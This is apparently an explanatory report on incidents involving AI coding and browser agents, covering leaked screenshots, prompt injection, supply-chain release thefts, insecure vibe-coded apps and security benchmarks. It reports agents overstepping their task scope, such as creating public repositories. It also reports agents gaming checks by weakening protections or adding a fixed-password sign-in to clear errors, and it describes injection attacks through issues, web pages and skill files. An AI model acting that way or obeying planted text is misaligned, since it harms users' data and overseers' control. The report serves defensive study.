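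A developer may ask an agent to change a page and attach before-and-after screenshots for reviewers. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but couldn't attach a picture. People got around this by dragging the picture into a browser window, which an agent working in a terminal can't do. The agents instead created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull requests. The reviewers saw the pictures they expected, but anyone else who found the repositories could see them too.

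Glow reproduced the leak in a laboratory, where the agent explained that it had to host the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, as in the Replit case, but the missing feature in GitHub's program supports this one. A browser might have prevented the leak, because the agent could have attached the images the way people do.

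Some of the images showed sensitive material, including billing records, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*. Heaton adds an internal payments console and unreleased features. Companies were unlikely to notice the leaks. According to Glow, 93% of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username, where a check of the company's own GitHub account would not find them. Programs that search for leaked passwords also generally scan text, not images.

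Glow sells security products and benefits from an alarming number, so its count deserves some caution. Glow had to decide which images were internal, which employer each personal account belonged to, and whether an agent or a person had uploaded the files. The news reports rely on Glow's figures and don't check them independently. The total, which averages roughly 40 images per organisation, is also a poor measure of harm, because an image of a customer's billing record is much more serious than one of a button that has moved. Anyone with the same tools can test the mechanism, so it is easier to believe than the count.

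Wang and colleagues tested it and saw no leak. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each ran the team's version of the task three times, unattended and without approval prompts, and neither published a screenshot. This is only slight evidence against Glow, because a product that leaks more than half the time could still have three clean runs, and the replication may lack some detail that led the original agents to their workaround.

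The employee's sign-in made the workaround possible. A developer can create public repositories under a personal username, so an agent with that developer's sign-in can too, even if its task concerns only one private project. If the agent had instead had a token limited to that project, it would have got an error, and the developer would have had to attach the pictures by hand. Wang and colleagues class the leaks as "unchecked authority", their term for high-impact actions that would require a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope if people took them.

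### Web pages that mislead an agent

Browsing also exposes an agent to prompt injection, a deliberate deception that the agents in Australia and on GitHub did not face. Any page the agent opens may contain text that a stranger planted for it. Jha and colleagues separate the information that shapes an agent's reasoning from its operational authority, the actions it is permitted to perform. A hostile page can corrupt the information, but the damage it can do depends on the agent's authority. A misled agent using the owner's profile might open the owner's email or change the hosting account, whereas one using a fresh profile without access to secrets can disclose little.

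Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks. Wang and colleagues judged 17 incidents with browser agents suitable for replication, and in 12 of them the agent followed text from an untrusted source. The group also rebuilt 12 published attacks of this kind on commercial products, not all of them browsers. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with a usable record, but the five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions.

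That result is encouraging, but it probably understates the danger because some of the rebuilt attacks lacked features of the real products. In four of them, the real product's interface displayed images in the agent's reply, and loading an image sent private data to the attacker without a click. Wang and colleagues reran eight of the attacks, some with such details restored. Five succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and between zero and four succeeded against each current model. A maker can prevent data from leaking through images without improving the model, by having the interface refuse to load images from unknown addresses.

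The choice of model matters more for planted instructions than for saved sign-ins. Across the replications that involved planted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of sessions. In the Medicare replication, the model used the saved sign-in in nearly every session, whichever company had made the model. A model that reliably ignores planted instructions may still use the user's account in ways the user never intended.

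Separate profiles reduce both dangers. An agent can read the open web in a profile with no sign-ins and use a second profile, signed in to one service, when it has to operate a dashboard. If a documentation page misleads the agent in the first profile, the agent has no signed-in session to misuse. The dashboard can still display text that strangers wrote, such as a customer's message or an error log entry, so the second profile needs an account with as few rights as the service allows.

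## Attackers who reach release credentials through coding agents

Strangers can leave text for a coding agent in places other than web pages. Software makers use agents to sort bug reports, which anyone can write, and developers install add-ons that strangers have published. Between July 2025 and February 2026, attackers stole credentials that let them publish altered versions of three developer tools: Amazon Q Developer, Nx and Cline. AI agents played a different part in each attack.

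### How outsiders get to use an agent's rights

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text that the model treats as instructions, and can then use the agent's permissions without a password. In Goel's small test, the agent followed instructions planted in a project's files in nine of ten runs.

Editors and agents load packages, extensions and plugins that outsiders publish. A malicious one attacks through its own code, which usually runs with the rights of the account that installed it. It doesn't have to mislead the model, so a model that ignores planted text is no protection against it.

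Either route does far more damage if it leads to a release credential, which lets its holder publish new versions of a program. An attacker who steals one can reach everyone who installs the next version, whereas a stolen database password can be used to harm one company and its customers. Many code editors install updates automatically.

People who use developer tools often have release credentials of their own, so one theft can lead to more. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes a self-spreading program that attackers hid in a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The program collects credentials and can publish compromised versions of packages.

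### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent for editors and the terminal. On December 21, 2025, its makers set up a second agent, built on Claude Code, to sort the bug reports and requests on Cline's GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, anyone with a GitHub account could post there, and the agent that read the posts could run commands.

Cline had allowed this agent to read its code on GitHub but not to change it. However, the agent shared part of its workspace with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions, and that job had the release credentials. An outsider who misled the agent could therefore eventually obtain those credentials.

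Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December. His *Clinejection* (2026) explains that credentials for test versions were as dangerous as those for ordinary releases because the two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, not to one product, and because Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release.

Khan reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach the company several more times over the next five weeks. He got no useful reply and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the marketplace tokens, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. npm's management page then showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

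On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials, and Khan passed the warning on to Cline. Cline answered the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens, but a test would have shown that the old npm token still worked.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version almost eight hours later and marked the altered one as unsafe. By then people and automated systems had downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times, according to Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. The security company StepSecurity, for which Likhith writes, had flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, partly because it lacked the usual proof of where it was built. npm doesn't require that proof, so it went on distributing the release.

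The editor extensions were unaffected, which probably spared a great many people. Khan notes that Cline had recently celebrated five million installations.

#### How serious it was

The altered version was the same as the previous one except that it also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent. Cline says OpenClaw is legitimate and poses no security risk. The official advisory, OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low.

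Likhith disagrees with the low rating because OpenClaw keeps running in the background with broad access to files and commands, which could give an attacker lasting access. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the altered release installed the newest version, so that flaw probably didn't matter here. The low rating is fair for what happened but understates the danger, since the thief could have used the same token to publish a program that stole every user's passwords.

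#### Was the agent really the way in?

Nobody has publicly proved that the thief got in through the agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3. He calls the agent the most obvious path, but he could not confirm that the thief used it. The path was usable, because when he tested it on his own copy of the project, the agent followed his planted text every time. Cline describes the same path but has not published a record of the theft.

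Cline told Khan that its ordinary releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that rule applied to Cline's own release process, so a person with the npm token could skip it by publishing directly.

#### What Cline changed

Cline removed the sorting agent and says any replacement will be read-only and unable to run commands. It also stopped release jobs from reusing stored files that other jobs could have altered. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works. Khan had waited 39 days for a response, so Cline promised deadlines for answering security reports.

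Cline's most important change was to eliminate its long-lived npm token. It now publishes only through a pipeline that authenticates to npm separately for each release. Likhith writes that earlier releases already used this method, while Cline lists it as a fix. Both can be right if Cline had adopted the method earlier but left the old token valid.

### Amazon Q Developer and Nx

In July 2025, an attacker added code to the Amazon Q Developer extension for the VS Code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a GitHub token whose scope was too broad. The token allowed changes to the extension's public code, and the release process automatically included the attacker's change in version 1.84.0. The attacker did not need an AI agent to get the token, which AWS (2025) traces in a companion notice to CodeBuild,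 its service for building and testing software.

The agent was meant to do the damage afterwards. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* says the added code was designed to call Q Developer's own command-line agent. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), the aim was to delete users' files and cloud resources.

Amazon shipped the code to customers, but a syntax error by the attacker kept it from running. As far as AWS's advisory shows, nothing else protected the people who had installed the bad version. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the version and released a clean one, 1.85.0.

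A month later, attackers stole the npm token of Nx, a tool for building large software projects. *S1ngularity*, the post-mortem by Nx's maker (Strumpflohner, 2025), reports about six million installs a week. The Hacker News (2025) reports 3.5 million weekly downloads, perhaps because it counts only the main package.

The weakness was in an automated check of proposed code changes that did not use AI. Nx introduced the check on August 21, 2025, and Khan warned about it on X about six hours later. The company withdrew it the next day but overlooked older copies of the project that still contained it, according to the full advisory, OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)*. Attackers used one of those copies to steal the token on August 24 and began publishing malicious versions two days later.

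Those versions searched each victim's computer for credentials and posted any they found to a public GitHub repository under the victim's name. They also tried to get AI tools already on the computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to help with the search. Such tools are useful to a thief because their users have often already allowed them to read files. Nx did not report in either of its accounts how often the tools complied.

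The main malicious packages were available for four hours. Strumpflohner gives that figure for all of them, but the advisory lists two smaller packages that npm removed only the next morning. Some victims had no project that used Nx. Their editor had an Nx extension that installed the newest Nx package each time it started, to check the version number, so opening the editor during those four hours was enough to install a malicious version.

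| Incident | How the attacker got the credential | What the altered release did | The AI agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably by misleading the agent that sorted bug reports | Installed OpenClaw | Probable entry point; the product under attack was also a coding agent |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | From a build service | Failed to run; meant to delete files and cloud resources | Intended instrument; also the product under attack |
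| Nx, August 2025 | Through an ordinary automated check | Searched for credentials and published them | Instrument |

A model that never followed planted instructions might have protected Cline's token, but it would not have protected Amazon's or Nx's. Narrower or shorter-lived credentials would have helped all three companies. The Nx attackers waited two days before using the stolen token, and whoever had Cline's token could still use it eight days after the company thought it had been revoked.

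Nx's main fix, like Cline's, was to adopt "trusted publishing". npm then accepts a release only from a pipeline that the package's maker has named, so there is no permanent token to steal. An attacker who controls the pipeline could still publish, so Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a flaw in the method itself that exposed packages with a combined 10 million downloads. Cline's original mistake has also recurred. In November, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described a prompt injection weakness in an agent that labelled bug reports for OpenAI's Codex, and showed how it could be a step towards a tampered release of Codex.

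### Flaws in Cursor and Windsurf

Researchers have also found flaws in the editors that developers run on their own machines, including Cursor. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31854*, prompt injection through text on a website could make Cursor run commands the user had not intended, if the attacker also bypassed its list of permitted commands. Cursor fixed this in version 2.0. Geordie's *Technical Advisory* covers five more flaws in Cursor 1.7 and earlier, published in October 2025, that could let an attacker run code on a developer's machine.

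Cursor and Windsurf also had a weakness in their extension recommendations. Both are modified versions of Microsoft's VS Code and had inherited its list of recommended extensions. But they get extensions from a different registry, Open VSX, and Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* explains that many of the recommended ones didn't exist there. An attacker could have claimed one of the unused names, and the editor would then have recommended the attacker's extension.

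Koi, the security company that found the problem, praises the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, for quickly checking the names and tightening security. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* adds that some of the companies Koi had notified had not responded by the time it was published.

These were weaknesses that researchers reported, but on October 29, 2026, an attacker reached Cursor's users with a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension. Cursor's own marketplace offered the copy for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) gives Cursor's estimate that the copy affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user turns this off, and the malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, without involving an AI model.

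The code sent the attacker details of the computer, including the names of environment variables but not the secrets stored in them. It also tried to set up remote login. According to Cursor, this failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

Cursor removed the extension, had the attacker's server taken offline, temporarily closed the marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service. Updating to the next clean version left some of the attacker's settings in place, so users still had to remove them. By November 2, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had explained how the copy had appeared under Anthropic's verified account. An Anthropic employee wrote that the attacker had used access to Cursor's marketplace and had not broken into Anthropic.

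Other makers have had similar problems with plugins. Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) describes a September flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These agents could lock a plugin to a reviewed version but didn't check that they had received that version. In June, Amazon disclosed that its Q Developer plugins could automatically run commands hidden in a malicious project. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), this happened only if the user had agreed to trust the project, and the flaw affected versions of the underlying software before 1.65.0.

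### Files that agents are supposed to obey

The makers could fix those flaws because the software was doing something they had not intended. Instruction files are harder to deal with because agents are supposed to follow them.

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described a file found on a customer's computer that was disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines and written to make Codex install a malicious package. Forever's product blocked the package, but in the company's isolated tests, Codex ran the program the file specified in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code followed a similar file in about half of the tests, which could expose its login token. Forever sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, the company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic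 have nothing to patch.

A much larger test used skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Developers download them from public collections and copy them between projects, usually checking them less than other code. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (August 2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues took 471 harmful commands from a library that security teams use for testing. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 malicious skill files.

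The researchers put each file into a project and asked two agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, to build a simple web app there. They counted an attack as successful if the agent said it would run the harmful command or had already run it. By that measure, the attack succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of Gemini CLI's runs and 71.6% to 74.0% of Qwen Code's. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote of three AI judges, and the higher one also counts clear statements that the vote missed.

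The choice of model used to write the description made little difference. The type of command mattered more, at least for Qwen Code, which complied with commands to send data out of the computer in only 38.5% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had seldom recognised the danger. More often, it overlooked the instruction, or mentioned it and continued with the web app. Agents recognised the command as dangerous and refused it in just 2% of all runs.

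These percentages are based on what the agents announced. Yang and colleagues could confirm that a harmful command had executed in only one of 5,629 completed runs. They attribute this to stopping each run after 120 seconds and restricting what the agent could write. That is plausible, but an agent that announces a command may also change course when it reads the script, and the study can't show how often that would happen.

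The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Every action was approved automatically, and the request told the agents to look for available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. The researchers used one task and one disguise template. They regard their rates as a lower bound because a cleverer disguise might work better, but that is hard to accept without confirmed execution.

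Qwen Code's figure is less certain than Gemini CLI's. One AI judge alone would have put it at 22% and another at 95%, because Qwen Code often mentioned the command without clearly committing to it. One of the researchers checked 240 transcripts without seeing the judges' votes, and the resulting estimate for Qwen Code was 71%, plus or minus about five points.

Wang and colleagues recreated published prompt injection attacks and saw almost no harm from current models. However, they counted actual harm, while Yang and colleagues mostly counted stated intentions. The two studies also tested different models, and an agent has more reason to obey a skill file than a sentence on a stranger's web page.

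Malicious skills seem uncommon in public collections. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. A developer's chance of installing one could be higher, because attackers can imitate the names of popular skills and well-known brands.

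## Apps put online by people who have not read the code

An app can expose its users' data even if nobody attacks the agent that built it and the agent does what the app's owner asks. The agent writes code that works but lets strangers read the database, and the owner, who can't read code, publishes it. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane soon noticed their losses because data had disappeared, but a leak leaves the original data in place, so the owner may never find out.

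### From a description to a public site

Lovable, a Swedish service, is a hosted app builder like Replit. The owner of a dog-grooming salon might ask for a booking site, look at a preview, request a few changes and click a button to publish. The agent designs the database, builds the sign-in page and decides who can read which records, probably without the owner realizing there were decisions to make. By early 2026, Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day (Deng, Fan and Meng, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, 2026).

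Before a careful software company releases code, a colleague reads it, someone works out which users may see which records, and testers try to break in. With an AI app builder, the owner can publish an app without any of these checks. The preview shows the owner whether the features work, but not whether the app is secure. Some platforms add an automatic check, such as the security scan that Replit runs during publishing.

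Reading the code afterwards is a big job even for a professional. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source apps that AI had written almost entirely. The median app had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, and about eight days passed between its first and last saved change.

### A customer table that the browser can reach

Suppose the salon's database has a customer table with three rows, for Ana, Ben and Chloe, each with a phone number and a home address. In a traditional design, Ana's browser contacts a program on the salon's server. That program checks who she is, and only it can query the database.

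In many vibe-coded apps, the visitor's browser connects directly to the database through a service such as Supabase, using a key that any visitor can find in the web page. Supabase is designed to work this way. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* that the public key is safe if the database has row-level security, which is a set of rules for who may read or change each row. The salon needs a rule that lets signed-in customers read only their own row.

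| Request | Result with the rule | Result without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens her account page, which asks for her row | Ana's row | Ana's row |
| Ana alters the request to ask for every row | Ana's row | All three rows |
| A stranger with no account asks for every row | Nothing | All three rows |

The owner tries only the first request, and the app looks and works the same with or without access rules. Signing in as a second customer, Ben, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the page would then request only Ben's row. That limit doesn't protect anyone's data, since the page's code runs on the visitor's computer and the visitor can change it. Changing data needs rules too, because without them a stranger could change Ben's address or mark a bill as paid.

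Even when an access rule exists, it can be wrong. A rule that lets any signed-in user read the table keeps out the stranger but not Ana. A reviewer will recognise the mistake only if they know that a salon's customers shouldn't see each other's addresses.

### Lovable: 170 exposed projects

On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, found that rules of this kind were missing from Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. He could read the email addresses of about 500 users. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that he and a colleague, Kody Low, then scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate access rules in 170 of them, or about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to outside services.

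The true share may have been higher, because the scan examined only home pages and nothing behind a sign-in. But a script did the counting, so some of the open tables may have held data that was already public. Replit also stood to gain from a rival's embarrassment. There is little doubt about the weakness, because an engineer at the software company Palantir found it independently and wrote in April about extracting people's home addresses and debt amounts.

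Lovable released a security scanner on April 24. Palmer objects that it checked only whether a table had any rule, not whether the rule was right. In May, he could still read data on Linkable without signing in, and he added a record marked as paid. He says a Lovable employee maintained that site, so customers' inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

Palmer published the flaw at the end of May in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's copy of the record, gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The American copy, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, marks the entry as disputed. Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app.

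### Moltbook: an open database behind a famous site

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, became famous within days in January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for it, according to SecurityBrief UK.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the company's researchers found the forum's database exposed after only minutes of ordinary browsing. The forum kept its data in Supabase without row-level rules, so anyone with the public key could read and change all of it. The database held 1.5 million tokens, which a stranger could have used to post as any agent on the site, as well as 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys to unrelated services, including OpenAI's, that people had shared because they thought the messages were private. Jameson O'Reilly, a security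 researcher, found the same weakness independently. Wiz doesn't report that any criminal took the data.

Wiz traces the exposure to a single setting, but its timeline suggests the repair was harder than changing one setting. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31, and the first fix came 83 minutes later, covering the tables of agents and their owners. Private messages were still exposed, and anyone could still edit any post. It took four rounds of fixes over almost three hours to close every gap Wiz had found.

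Because the posts were open to editing, an attacker could also have added a prompt injection to a popular post that thousands of agents might read.

Schlicht's team accepted the report and thanked Wiz, so there was no dispute like Lovable's. Schlicht also had expert help within a day of the site becoming famous, which the owner of an unknown salon's booking site would not have.

### An audit of 200 live apps

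The best evidence of how common such flaws are comes from the audit by Deng and colleagues, which Jha and colleagues also cite in their survey. The researchers searched GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable. They kept only those in which AI had made the first saved change and at least 90% of both the later changes and the lines of code. Of the resulting web apps, 984 were online, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random.

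Two AI agents audited every app, each using two different sets of security instructions. A third agent then tested whether each reported flaw could be exploited, and two of the researchers checked the remaining flaws against the code and the live site. They confirmed 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 apps, 182 had at least one, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws as high or critical in severity. The most common kind, broken access control, which includes missing row-level rules, affected 64% of the apps. Injection flaws, which let text from a visitor run as code or as a database command, affected 54%, and faulty sign-in affected 51.5%. The results were similar for the Claude Code and Lovable projects.

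More than half of the flaws (55.5%) broke a rule that nobody had stated, such as that the server must check whether a user may see a record. Others had odder causes. One app's sign-in code contained a note to add the password check later, but nobody added it, so anyone who knew a user's email address could get in. In another project, the agent followed an instruction to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which merely shifts each letter along the alphabet. A third app exported backups of its database and relied on the user to keep them out of the public code repository, but the user didn't know to do that and published them.

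Human programmers make all of these mistakes too, and the audit can't show how much more often AI makes them. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that tracks weaknesses in web software, reports broken access control in 3.74% of applications. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing that figure with the audit's 64%, because the two differ in scope and method. Four AI audits and two human reviewers will probably find far more in an app than a routine scan does. A fair comparison would need similar apps written by people and audited in the same way.

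The audit shows that live vibe-coded apps usually have serious flaws, but it doesn't show that their owners would have done better by hiring an inexperienced programmer. Without AI, many of them would probably have had no app. Even if AI's code is no worse than a beginner's, AI lets more people put an unsafe database online.

### Code that works and code that is secure

Researchers have been measuring this problem since the first AI coding assistants appeared. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites early studies in which about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot generated were vulnerable. Those assistants wrote short pieces of code. Newer tests give an agent a whole project and measure separately whether its code works and whether it is safe.

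The best-known benchmark is SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues built from 186 features in open-source Python projects (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025). Human programmers had added each feature with a security flaw and later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature, described it to an agent without mentioning security, and tested whether the agent's version worked and whether it was secure. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent that completed the most tasks produced a working feature in 57% of them, but a working and secure one in only 11.8%. About four out of five working solutions were therefore insecure. In one, the password check responded faster for some accounts than others. Someone trying out the sign-in page would not notice the difference, but an attacker could use it to work out which usernames existed.

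SusVibes doesn't compare agents with people either. The researchers chose only tasks that human programmers had failed the first time.

Newer models do better. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version with 200 tasks and publishes the results in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Haynes (2026) adds the company's September scores in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

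| Agent and model | Date | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The secure share in the last column tripled in half a year, which is real progress. But someone who accepts any code that works faces about the same risk as before. With Claude Sonnet 4, about 48% of all tasks produced code that worked but was insecure. With Claude Fable 5.1, the figure is about 50%, because the newer model completes many more tasks.

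The tool that runs the model also matters. Endor Labs found that the earlier Claude Fable 5's security score rose from unremarkable to 29% when the company switched to running it in Cursor. Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it benefits from low scores, though its benchmark builds on the published academic one.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures from a harder test, which turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. Five of the six models tested produced working code about 90% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks. These rates probably overstate the danger in everyday code, because the researchers favoured difficult cases when choosing vulnerabilities. Many of the researchers work at Alibaba, but its model, Qwen, ranked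 in the middle of the six.

Their breakdown by type of flaw matters more for app builders than the overall score. The models did best on memory errors, where 34% of attempts were working and secure. For flaws that reveal information to the wrong people, such as the salon's missing rule, the figure was 0.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that avoiding memory errors is part of writing code well, whereas nothing in the code indicates which data an app should withhold.

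Results are better on small, self-contained tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 models write 380,800 short programs. Every model family now produces more secure code than it did two versions ago, but all still produce some programs that work but are insecure. Among the newest flagship models, the share of such programs ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Some new versions also brought back flaws that their predecessors had avoided, so an app's owner can't assume that upgrading the model will make the next version of the app safer.

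### Asking for secure code

In 2025, asking an agent for secure code hardly helped. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly which kind of weakness to avoid, the share of its solutions that were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the share reached 14.5%, but the agent broke more features.

Current models respond much better to requests for secure code. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was secure rose from about 25% to 46%, and two of the other three models gained more than 15 points with almost no loss of function. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) also reports substantial gains from a general security instruction when three current agents build the server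 side of a new app. It finds that insecure code already in a project makes an agent's additions less secure, so a beginner's early mistakes may spread as the app grows.

The reminder helped least with flaws that reveal information, where the salon most needs help, and results for those flaws stayed near the bottom. An owner would probably do better to state the policy, for example that customers may see only their own records. That takes no technical knowledge, but the owner has to realise that the app needs such a policy.

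Deng and colleagues tested requests like those ordinary users might make. They took 70 of the flaws from their audit, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times for each set-up.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| The same, adding that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
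| The same, with a set of security instructions installed | 11.9% |
| The same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Short request, weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Short request, stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |

The original agent might not have repeated every old mistake either, so the first row doesn't show that a newer model avoids three quarters of them. The differences between rows are more informative. Adding a few words about production more than halved the rate, and switching to the strongest model didn't change it. The detailed request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgement. A beginner who pastes in technical instructions from elsewhere may therefore end up with a less secure app.

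In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. An owner who doesn't read the code won't see a comment that a programmer might have acted on.

Training may help with this. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that agents that wrote working but insecure code were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for hidden risks as agents whose working code was secure. The researchers trained a model on planning and testing as well as writing code, and the model's SusVibes score rose by 11.5 points.

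### What a scanner can and can't settle

A platform can scan an app before publishing it. A scanner can easily detect a missing access rule, but detecting a wrong one is harder because it requires information about who is supposed to see the data. Palmer's complaint about Lovable's first scanner was serious because an app could pass the check with a rule that protected nothing, which would falsely reassure its owner.

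AI auditors can look deeper, and those in the audit by Deng and colleagues found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice app that is insecure on purpose. But on the 200 real apps, they produced 2,125 distinct reports, of which only 1,186 passed the later checks. A salon owner using the same tool would get a list in which nearly half the warnings were mistaken or unconfirmed, with no way to tell which.

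The owner could ask the agent to fix everything on the list, but repairs can introduce new flaws. The audit traced 8.4% of the flaws to repairs in which an agent made an error message go away by weakening a protection. In one case, the agent got around a sign-in error by adding a second way to sign in, with a fixed password.

Professionals have a version of this problem. Haynes calculates that Claude Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions for about $10 each, but that the same test run created roughly $7,800 worth of work for human reviewers, because someone has to read every solution to find out which ones are secure. People who can't read code would have to pay someone for that review or go without it.

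### Platform or publisher

Lovable has a point when it says that customers are responsible for the apps they publish. Only the publisher knows whether a table of names and phone numbers is a private customer list or a public staff directory. The publisher also decides to collect the data and put the app online.

But this argument holds only if publishers can carry out the duty they have accepted. Deng and colleagues describe a mismatch in which the agent does most of the design, while the user remains responsible for security but often lacks the skill to judge that design. Palmer wants platforms to make the safe configuration the default, and Wiz drew the same lesson from Moltbook. Jha and colleagues also conclude that people who build apps entirely through conversation need secure defaults and automatic checks before publication.

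A safe default is to keep every new database table closed until a rule opens it. A forgotten rule then produces an empty page, which the owner notices at once. If tables are open by default, the page works normally and the owner sees no sign that a rule is missing. The safe default isn't enough by itself, because an agent that has to fix an empty page may simply open the table to everyone. The platform could guard against that by listing, just before publication, the data that strangers will be able to read, in words any salon owner would understand, such as "anyone on the internet can read your customers' addresses".

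This would divide the work sensibly, since the platform knows what the rules allow and the publisher knows whether that is right. But it would not settle who pays if data leaks anyway. Jha and colleagues point out that common security standards are based on the assumption that people write, review and approve changes. They think standards bodies and regulators still have to agree on who is liable for a flaw in code that no person has examined.

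## Studies that count agent failures and reproduce them

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each reached a large audience, which is partly why people know so much about their losses. But a few famous cases can't show which failures are common, or which of several possible causes mattered. In 2026 several research groups studied those questions. Some counted complaints or read the logs of ordinary work, and one rebuilt reported incidents to see whether current models would cause the same harm again.

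### Complaints on GitHub

Many makers of coding tools have a public GitHub page where users report problems in posts called issues. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three AI models voted on which issues described a safety failure and kept 789. Human reviewers then removed set-up errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, which left 547 confirmed failures.

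In one of the 547 cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data or the prices. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, created duplicates of other services and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

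Only 2 of the 547 issues involved oversized purchases like this one, although 48 cost the user money in some way. The table gives the five most common types of failure, and an issue can count under more than one.

| Type of failure | Issues | Share of the 547 |
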